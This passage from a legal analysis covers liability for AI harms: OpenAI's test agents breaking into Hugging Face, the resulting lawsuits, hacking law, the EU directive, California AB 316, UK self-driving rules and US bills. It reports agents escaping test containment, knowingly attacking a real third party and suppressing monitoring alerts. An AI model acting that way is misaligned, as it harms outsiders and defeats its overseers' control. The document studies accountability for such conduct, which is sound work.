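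Hugging Face, the victim, asked OpenAI for help rather than calling for it to be punished. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, urged OpenAI to practise "radical transparency", release the details of the attack for others to study, and provide $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

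State officials blamed OpenAI directly. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that saw the hack as evidence that OpenAI had failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly. The announcement says that OpenAI had "released" the model, which is misleading because the main model involved was one that OpenAI kept for internal use. This matters legally because product liability mostly concerns things that a company sells or supplies, and Hugging Face never bought anything.

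Federal law enforcement was more cautious. At a congressional hearing in September, Senator Josh Hawley questioned the FBI's director, Kash Patel, about such hacks. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Patel wanted to focus on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He said the authorities couldn't punish people who had lawfully made something that a criminal then altered and spread. But no criminal altered OpenAI's agents, and Patel's answer didn't address what should happen when a developer's own test causes the harm. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. By 24 September the FBI had not announced any investigation.

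The same report quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, who compared the developers to someone who keeps a tiger without locking its cage. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. Nelson blames the owner for carelessness in leaving the cage unlocked. The traditional legal rule for wild animals is stricter and makes the keeper pay for injuries even if the cage was properly locked. Nelson wasn't sure that AI models were as dangerous as tigers.

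### Replacing "agent" with "employee"

At a Senate hearing around the end of September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested taking any of the long reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

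Comparing the agents to employees shows how serious their conduct was. If 700 employees had spent a weekend breaking into another company, few people would have been satisfied with a technical report. American companies can also be criminally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden the conduct.

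However, Ohm's comparison replaces the agents with an employee, who has a state of mind that the law recognises and that a court can attribute to the employer. American law has traditionally treated a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a program has no guilty mind to attribute. The comparison shows that the result can depend on whether a human or a machine carried out the same steps. That is a strong argument for changing the law, but prosecutors have to apply the current law.

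### Why the hacking law is hard to apply

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance that tells prosecutors to be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time of the break-in, the facts that made it unauthorised. On the published evidence, nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face until the attack was over.

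Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the CFAA as it stands. Bailey also doubted that amending the act would necessarily help, because such laws are supposed to apply the same way to any technology.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think a case against OpenAI is plausible. They cite a provision that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation "and as a result of such conduct, recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could be reckless if it removed a capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit software and left it some connection to outside networks, all of which OpenAI did.

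The difficulty is that the recklessness in this provision concerns the damage. The access itself must still be intentional. Both of the court cases that Cohen and colleagues cite illustrate the problem:

- In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another and crashed many of them. He had not meant to crash them, but he had written the program to enter computers without permission, and an appeals court upheld his conviction.
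- In 2021 a judge let drivers pursue a claim that a Porsche software update had damaged their cars. Porsche did not want to damage the cars, but it did intend to send the update.

Morris and Porsche intended to gain access but not to cause damage, while OpenAI seems to have intended neither. It wanted its agents to break into software, but only targets it had set up for the purpose and was entitled to attack. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that choosing to run dangerous agents with a route to the outside world amounts to intending whatever access they gain. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

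The CFAA lets people who suffer damage or loss sue for compensation. Hugging Face could try this, but it would still have to show that someone violated the act. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to give priority to cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally, but the order does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

### When repeated accidents become knowledge

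Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that only the organisation responsible for the first such hack can say it did not know its models could behave like that. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju said, the developer responsible for the next one would be acting at least knowingly.

The argument is persuasive about what developers should expect, but it moves too quickly from a known risk to a known act. Suppose that one test run in a thousand ends in a break-in, and that a company carries out 5,000 independent runs. The chance of at least one break-in is:

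1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.993

The company can be practically certain that its programme will harm somebody, but it has good reason to expect no harm from any particular run, and it doesn't know who the victim will be. Courts have generally hesitated to treat such statistical certainty as knowledge. A builder who puts up enough towers can be nearly sure that a worker will eventually die, but we don't say that the builder knowingly killed that worker.

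Earlier incidents are better evidence of recklessness, but they also help to prove negligence, because they show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger. A builder who knows how often workers fall and provides no harnesses is clearly at fault, whatever the law calls it.

Kajunju's exception for the first organisation may not protect OpenAI. The Hugging Face hack was the first of these incidents to become public, but the company's own agents had already escaped its controls in May and June. A court would have to decide whether seeing them reach the internet without permission was enough warning that they might attack someone.

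### The non-profit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. The suit's central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST relies on California's hacking law instead of the CFAA. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's allegation that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed, or "cause[d] to be accessed", Hugging Face's computers. The wording about causing access suits these facts better than the federal law does, because it covers someone who causes a break-in without carrying it out. LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, so it alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or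 officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

Striking evidence supports the claim about the agents, since OpenAI published reasoning in which one of them called the attack arguably unauthorised. But a court would first have to accept that software can know something in the legal sense and that its knowledge counts as the company's. The claim about employees is more conventional. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok without proper safeguards". To prove wilful blindness, LASST would have to show that people at OpenAI strongly suspected the agents were breaking into other organisations' computers and deliberately avoided finding out, whereas a failure to pass on a warning from May looks more like disorganisation.

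LASST also cites a new California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case.

The group brought its claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs sue over business practices that break other laws. It therefore has to prove the hacking offence only to the civil standard of "more likely than not". The group also argues that OpenAI's practice of leaving others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions is unfair in itself. This second claim doesn't depend on the hacking law, so it could survive even if the hacking claim fails on the question of knowledge.

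A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to the incident, and in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation's diverted staff time can count as such a loss. OpenAI might still question whether the incident harmed LASST, since the group already campaigns for safe technology.

LASST wants a court order, not compensation. The order would bar OpenAI from engaging in unfair practices or knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing others to do so. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hoped it would push the industry to change how it develops AI. But an order against knowing access would do little to prevent another attack that nobody at the company knew about. To be effective, the order would need to require something specific, such as monitoring every test in which agents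 attack software. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued the company in the same court. He also uses the Unfair Competition Law, but focuses on how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes his view that the hack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment".

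OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, according to the state's complaint, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation, partly by answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted documents. The more of these incidents happened before July, the more they would help him show that the hack was foreseeable.

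His other claim is that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning they interfere with rights the whole community shares. This claim avoids much of the trouble with the CFAA. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Under that approach, Bonta would need to show that OpenAI knew about the hazard it was creating, but not that anyone knew about a particular break-in.

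| | LASST v. OpenAI | California v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Main claims | Breach of the state's hacking law; unfair business practices | Unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices; public nuisance |
| What OpenAI allegedly knew | That agents were accessing computers without permission, or it chose not to find out | That its models were dangerous and its testing environment was flawed |
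| What the plaintiff wants | A court order | A court order, civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of profits |
| OpenAI's reply | "Completely without merit" | The state is singling it out over a problem that every major lab has found |

The civil penalties could be small. They are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be:

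80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI would hardly notice that amount. The figure would be far larger if the court instead counted every person who saw or heard a deceptive statement about safety. With a million people, it would be $5 billion. Courts have some freedom in deciding what to count, so the deception claim could be worth much more than the claim about the hack. An order to surrender profits might yield little, because OpenAI was only testing the research model, not selling it.

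On 22 November Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling had been reported in either lawsuit by then.

### The defence that every lab has the problem

OpenAI is right that other companies have had similar incidents. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic said that a configuration error had left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models that they had no access. Meta also blamed a configuration error after one of its models reached the internet and hacked another company. Google later disclosed a similar incident, according to ABC News.

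These incidents are not all the same person's fault. A model that believes it is offline may mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. If that happened in Anthropic's tests, the main fault was in the configuration and what staff told the models, and the models' behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would knowingly attack an outsider. OpenAI's agents, however, knew that Hugging Face was a real third party, and several said so in their reasoning.

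The argument that everyone has the problem is a fairly weak defence. A whole industry can be careless, and courts have long held that following common practice does not prove that a company took reasonable care. Other developers' experience may instead show that the danger was easy to foresee. But Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, so they can't show what OpenAI should have known before July. They will count against any developer that has a similar accident from now on.

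### Candour as evidence

Both lawsuits draw on material that OpenAI chose to publish. Bonta cites the company's statements that its internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years.

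VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect this to happen often. Much of product liability depends on what a company knew and could foresee, and no other industry has described its own dangers so publicly. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," they write, and they predict that company lawyers will press their colleagues to say less. If that happens, researchers could lose the accounts needed to judge how a misspecified objective caused harm. Most of what the public knows about why the agents acted as they did comes from reports that OpenAI could have declined to publish or support.

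General warnings probably matter less in court than feared. A chief executive who says that AI could be catastrophic has not admitted that a particular test was unsafe. A note from late May recording that an agent had reached the internet is much more damaging, and a plaintiff can demand internal records whether or not the company publishes anything. VandeHei and Allen also give the companies' likely answer, that they often spoke about the dangers and worked to reduce them. A warning supports that defence if the company then took careful precautions, but it helps the plaintiff if the company switched off its monitors.

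Companies also take a legal risk when they don't disclose incidents. Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI disclosed too few, and a company that hides a danger while advertising its safety risks a claim for deception. Cohen and colleagues advise that before a company reduces a model's safeguards, it should record the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness.

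The pressure to say less will be strongest in reports written after an accident, because the company has little to gain in court from explaining its mistakes. Transport investigations offer a partial solution. The NTSB could describe Uber's failings in detail without deciding a lawsuit, because lawyers seeking damages can use the underlying facts but not the agency's reports. METR and Redwood have no such protection. They also needed OpenAI's agreement to investigate, and the next company to have an accident may not agree.

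## Laws that settle in advance who pays

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face hack could last for years, and much of the argument will be about what OpenAI knew before its agents broke in. Legislators can avoid some of that argument by deciding in advance who must pay for harm. California has only ruled out one defense, while Britain, under its new scheme, will not let a car drive itself on public roads until a company has accepted responsibility for how it drives.

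### The airline that blamed its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small claims case, involved the kind of excuse California has removed. Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

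Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected it. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) summarises the ruling as holding the airline just as responsible for what its chatbot told customers as for what was on its website.

The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, and nobody showed that the chatbot's objective was at fault. But the same argument would suit a company whose system found a harmful way to raise its score, because the company could truthfully say that no human chose the method.

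California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue as a defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The rule covers those who specify the objective, deploy the system or operate it, and anyone who retrains another company's model. The definition of AI refers to systems with "explicit or implicit objectives" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), so the rule should apply whether developers wrote the goal down or the system learned it in training.

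AB 316, which Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls "narrow but targeted", creates no new right to sue. Californians were already liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted when it considered the bill. A plaintiff must still prove negligence or some other wrong. The defendant keeps every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may also blame other people or organisations for part of the harm. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify these points, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

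The defences that AB 316 still allows could let companies make much of the barred argument in another form. A company may not argue that its agent decided by itself to rob a bank, but it may argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the robbery. Its main evidence would be how surprising the agent's decision was. AB 316 makes the most difference when the company did foresee the risk. Without the law, that company could still have argued that the machine's independent choice broke the chain of causation, much as courts once held that a person's suicide did.

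### What the European directive requires

The European Union has changed who pays as well as what defendants may argue. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

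Software is a product under the directive, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. An AI developer counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells somebody else's system under its own name. This answers the question that *Garcia* left open in the United States. But information is not a product, so a chatbot company might still argue that a dangerous answer was only information, like the advice in the mushroom book.

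A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts have to judge its safety rather than its fitness for use. This test suits cases of misspecified objectives because a company cannot defend a dangerous system by showing that it did what its designers intended. Warnings alone do not make a defective product safe, and manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including by children.

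Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates and machine learning. If a system learns so much that it counts as substantially modified, the law treats it as a new product, and the ten-year limit on claims restarts.

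The directive's recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide judges but do not bind them by themselves, go further. One states that manufacturers that give a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This covers Matthias's galloping robot dog almost exactly, because its maker designed a toy that could invent new ways of moving. Under the directive, the company must pay for the child's injuries whether or not it deserves blame.

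A manufacturer still escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The makers of the hospital algorithm would have struggled with this defence, because the spending gap was already well known to scholars. The defence is stronger when a model has learned the wrong goal from a sound reward and no known test would have exposed the error. Courts will have to decide how the defence fits with the recital, because a company could argue that it could not have discovered a particular behaviour even though it knew that the product might develop new ones. Member states may abolish the defence for some kinds of product.

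### Evidence and presumptions

Proving a defect in an AI system can be expensive, and the evidence is usually in the defendant's files. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a European court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to compile documents that do not yet exist. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form people can understand. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

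The directive also lets a claimant prove one thing and have the court presume another. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

| What has to be shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
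| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proving the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult, but it is likely to exist | Whichever the claimant could not fully prove |

The presumption about malfunctions will rarely help in cases of misspecification, because nothing malfunctions. The last presumption, which applies when proof is too difficult, matters more. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a feed's ranking objective caused a teenager's depression. That could fail in a court that normally requires a high degree of probability, but under this presumption it could be enough to make the company prove the opposite. A claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the model works.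 In a European version of the Raines' lawsuit, the parents could ask for OpenAI's training records. If they could not tell from the records whether the reward or a failed safeguard had produced the replies, they might still benefit from the presumption.

### Harms the directive leaves out

The directive entitles only individuals to compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give anyone a claim.

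The directive therefore does not cover several harms from badly specified objectives. Tenants could not use it to recover rent that pricing software had inflated. A patient whom the hospital algorithm passed over could claim only if the missed care had damaged their health. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The directive would not help those customers, because their losses are financial.

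Hugging Face could not have used the directive either, because it is a company and the directive compensates only individuals. OpenAI also never released the main model involved, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither put the product on the market nor put it into service.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have filled some of these gaps. It would still have required fault, but it would have made fault easier to connect to the harm by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's breach of duty had caused an AI system's output. Companies as well as individuals could have relied on it, for any damage that national law recognised.

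The Hugging Face hack revived the debate. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by their level of risk, already provides a full rulebook. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says politicians are concerned that people and businesses lack full protection when companies' experiments cause harm. The AI Act can prevent some accidents, but fines under it go to public authorities, so a company in Hugging Face's position would still need another law to recover its losses.

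### Who drives a British self-driving car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for keeping each self-driving car safe and legal, which addresses the problem that left Rafaela Vasquez as the only person prosecuted after the Uber crash. The government may authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. The company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must register as the car's "authorised self-driving entity". The government must also set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

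The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally cannot be guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives itself, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. If the person has to take over, the car must issue a demand and allow enough time to respond, after which the person is responsible for the driving again. The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact, which would have been too late to meet that requirement.

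A regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the fault or suspend the car's authorisation, but the company does not simply inherit the driver's criminal liability. The company and its managers can also be prosecuted if they withhold safety information or give false information. A charge of dangerous driving is meant for one driver's conduct on one occasion, while a regulator can make the company change the rule in every car, so this seems a better response to a misspecified objective.

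An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. This leaves any technical dispute with a carmaker to the insurer, which has the money and the motive to pursue it.

This immunity would not have covered Vasquez, because the Act protects people who use an authorised system, and she was a test driver in an unfinished Uber prototype that relied on her supervision. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

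### Bills before the US Congress

The United States has no federal law that assigns responsibility for what AI agents do. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that is hard to apply to OpenAI. The Taiwanese news site Yam (2026) reports that an operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage, and a developer if it knew, or should have known, that its agent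 could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. State attorneys general could bring cases as well as the federal government (Yam, 2026).

Before introducing the bill, Hawley said it would make companies liable for "reckless design", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But the bill's standard for developers, "should have known", is closer to negligence, which is an unusually low threshold for a serious crime. It would also remove the main obstacle to a case like the one over Hugging Face. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability, so prosecutors would need to argue only about its safeguards.

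A second proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has proposed a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. An earlier bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, would apply product liability to AI systems and let both individuals and attorneys general sue developers.

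None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends at the start of January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Roll Call reports that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at a September hearing stressed competition with China, and that President Trump has urged restraint in regulating AI.

### One accident under five sets of rules

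A hypothetical carmaker, Halden, trains a self-driving car to arrive on time and penalises it during training for collisions and traffic offences. The car continues to learn after sale. One evening its software finds a leaked password, logs into a town's traffic-light network and turns the lights ahead of it green. The lights on the crossing road stay green too, and the car hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. The owner is reading a book in the driving seat, as the manual allows. The town has to repair its network. Halden had tested the car carefully on the road, but never checked whether it would try to get into other computer systems.

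| Rules | Who pays for the cyclist's injury | Who pays for the town's repairs | What Halden could still argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Halden, even if it was careful, provided the car was defective | Not covered, because the town is not a human being | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
| California, with AB 316 | Halden, if she proves negligence or a defective product | Halden, if the town proves negligence | The break-in was unforeseeable, or the town was careless with its password |
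| Britain | The car's insurer, which may then claim from Halden | Depends on ordinary negligence law | Against the insurer, that Halden was not at fault and the car was not defective |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Unclear, because hacking law mainly compensates for harm to computers | Halden, if it should have known the car could hack | Its safeguards were reasonable |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably the model's developer | Probably the model's developer | Depends on the final wording |

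The owner, who did nothing wrong, would probably pay nothing under any of these rules. The cyclist's prospects vary much more. In Britain, she is paid before the companies argue over liability. In the EU, she should easily be able to show that a car that tampers with traffic lights is less safe than the public expects. In California, much would depend on whether a reasonable carmaker would have considered the possibility of hacking. The publicity about OpenAI's agents would help her, though Halden would reply that nobody had trained its car to break into computers.

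The answers change if Halden bought the driving model from an AI company. If the model itself was defective, European law would let the cyclist claim all her losses from either company and leave the two to settle their shares. The draft SAFE AI Act would tend to make the AI company liable, but Transformer describes it as a bill about frontier AI, so it might not cover a specialised driving model.

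### The case for paying without fault

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate rule if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives a reason to expect such a risk, since a careful developer can still leave something important out of an objective.

Suppose that each run of an AI agent earns its developer $40. Even with every reasonable precaution, one run in 100,000 causes $5 million of harm to a stranger. The average harm per run is:

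$5,000,000 / 100,000 = $50

Each run therefore does $10 more harm than good, if we ignore any benefits to other people. Under a negligence rule, the careful developer pays nothing for these accidents and keeps running the agent. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $50 per run, so it has to make the agent safer, charge more or stop. Strict liability also gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators made a similar point about incentives at the September hearing. Paul Ohm, the law professor who compared OpenAI's agents to employees, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

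Another approach is vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise a business could escape liability for bad advice by replacing its doctors or lawyers with software. One advantage over product liability is that a court does not have to find a defect in an AI model that few people understand. It can ask whether the same conduct by an employee would have been wrongful. Vicarious liability could also cover the financial losses that the European directive leaves out.

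Even if the law treated AI agents like employees, courts would still have to decide who the employer is. When one firm hires out a crane together with its driver, courts usually ask which firm controlled how the driver worked. A deployer chooses an AI agent's tasks, but the developer's training largely determines how the agent carries them out. Courts would also have to decide when an agent had acted outside its job, because an employer is often not liable for an employee who was pursuing purely private ends. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass the test they had been given, at least at first, but a company could describe some of their later behaviour as private. If courts accepted that, companies would regain the defence that California has banned.

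### The objections

Strict liability could be too expensive for small developers, who cannot spread the cost of a rare disaster over many customers. The European directive makes some allowance for them by exempting free and open-source software developed outside any business. It also lets a larger manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small software maker, though injured people can still claim from either.

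But a small company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. If the developer in the example had only $200,000, it could lose no more than that. Its expected cost would be $2 per run instead of $50, so strict liability would hardly deter it, and most of the victim's losses would go unpaid. Compulsory insurance, as for British cars, deals with this better than an exemption would. The insurer would charge according to the risk, though it may find the risk of new systems hard to estimate. Some useful systems might then become unaffordable, particularly if their benefits go to people who do not pay for them.

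A rule that always makes the developer pay could also leave deployers careless. A hospital that knew the manufacturer would compensate every overlooked patient would have less reason to compare patients' scores with their health. Making the deployer pay first would keep it watchful, but deployers often cannot change the objective. It is probably best to let victims claim from either company, and let the one that pays recover a share from the other according to what each could have prevented. This works only if powerful developers cannot use their contracts to push the whole cost onto their customers. The Hawley–Murphy bill instead gives operators and developers separate duties.

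The remaining objection is that a company can pay without anyone being judged at fault. It might treat compensation as a business expense, and a grieving family might be compensated without ever learning who chose the objective or why. This is a loss, but lawsuits about fault often end without a finding of fault too. RealPage, Character.AI and Snap all settled before a court had ruled on their responsibility. Under the European directive, people can still bring separate claims based on fault, and its disclosure rules could help them find out what happened.

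Britain's scheme separates compensating the victim from finding out what went wrong. Once the insurer has paid, the cyclist's compensation does not depend on what anyone at Halden admits. The 2024 Act also provides for government inspectors who, like the NTSB's, investigate incidents to improve safety, not to establish blame or liability.
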